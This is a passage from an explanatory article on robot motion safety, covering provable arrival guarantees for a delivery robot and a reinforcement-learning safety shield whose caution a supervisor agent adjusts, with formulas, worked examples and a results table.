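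These results suggest that the delivery robot's planner should expect pedestrians to cooperate, but its shield should not. The planner can steer the robot slowly toward a gap that will probably open, and the shield can stop the robot if the gap stays closed. The robot will sometimes wait a long time, but a wrong guess about a pedestrian will cause a delay instead of a collision.

### Can a safe robot be proved to arrive?

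A robot that never moves is perfectly safe. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove *liveness* properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Their simplest case is a robot that drives along a straight, empty lane and must stop within a distance Δ of a target point. It limits its speed near the target to V_g, which must satisfy

V_g·T + V_g²/(2B) < 2Δ

As before, T is the longest time between checks and B is the braking power. For the delivery robot at 1 m/s, the left side is 0.35 metres, so the stopping zone must be longer than that. If it is, the robot can reach the zone and never overshoots it.

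"Can" is weaker than "will", because the rules also permit a robot that brakes forever. For a guarantee of arrival, Mitsch and colleagues remove the freedom to brake at any time and make the robot accelerate whenever it has room. It then always arrives within any deadline longer than

(V_g − v)/A + distance/V_g + V_g/B + T

The terms cover speeding up, driving to the zone, stopping and noticing the order to start. If the delivery robot starts from rest 20 metres from the zone, with A = 1 m/s², the deadline must be more than 21.6 seconds.

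They also prove that a robot can get across an intersection while another vehicle crosses its path. The robot passes in front or behind if there is room, and otherwise follows the passive safety rule. The proof requires the other vehicle to keep moving at some minimum speed, since no robot can pass a vehicle that stops on the crossing.

A version with a deadline is also possible here. Suppose a cyclist is 10 metres from the crossing point and never rides slower than 2 m/s, while the robot waits 2 metres away. The cyclist clears the crossing point within 5 seconds, the robot detects this within 0.1 seconds, and it covers its 2 metres in another 2 seconds, so a deadline of slightly more than 7.1 seconds is enough.

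These conditions fail in a crowd, where pedestrians stop to talk, turn round and arrive one after another. The proof covers only a single vehicle that never turns back. Mitsch and colleagues point out that an unrestricted obstacle could move to block each new path the robot chose. Any proof of arrival must rule this out, so it needs stronger assumptions about obstacles than the proof of passive safety does.

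### A shield with adjustable caution

A shield that is too strict also slows learning, because the robot rarely gets to try anything near an obstacle. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2025) address this in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* with a second learning agent, the *supervisor*, that adjusts the shield while the robot drives.

Their starting point is a shield based on *model predictive control*. At each step, it plans several moves ahead and looks for a safe action close to the one the learner proposed. In the usual version, a minimum distance from each obstacle is a hard constraint, and with several obstacles the program may find no solution. Dawood and colleagues replace these constraints with costs. In simplified form, the shield minimises

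c · (proposed action − executed action)² + control effort + Σ wᵢ / distanceᵢ

The sum covers the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. If all four weights wᵢ are equal, the robot often gets stuck among obstacles, so the supervisor sets each one separately. It also sets the weights, represented here by c, for staying close to the proposed speed and turning rate.

The supervisor receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise its penalty is the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by the distance to the nearest obstacle. A squared difference of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.5 at two metres but only 0.05 at 20 centimetres, so the supervisor learns to leave the robot's actions alone in open space and correct them near obstacles. The supervisor does not receive the goal's location. When the researchers gave it that information and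 a reward for reaching goals, collisions increased.

The simulated tests used three layouts, from five pillars to eight pillars and eight L-shaped walls. Each method trained for a million steps, three times per layout:

| Method | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), no safety method | many | most |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, two versions | fewer than plain SAC | fewer than plain SAC |
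| Fixed shield | none | fewest in the two harder layouts |
| Adjustable shield | close to none | more than the fixed shield in the harder layouts |

Some of the methods without a shield had up to 200 collisions. The adjustable shield had the highest ratio of goals to collisions in all three layouts, but Dawood and colleagues count zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero, which gives it an advantage over a shield that never fails. A shield with 1,000 goals and no collisions would score 1,000, while one with 2,000 goals and one collision would score 2,000. Accepting one collision in return for 1,000 more goals may be reasonable if the obstacle is a pillar, but not if it is a person.

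The trained system also ran on a real wheeled robot, and the weights rose as the robot approached obstacles, as intended. The penalties discourage closeness but don't forbid it, so a delivery robot would still need the braking rule. That rule would set the minimum distance from a lamp post, and the supervisor could decide how much extra room to leave.
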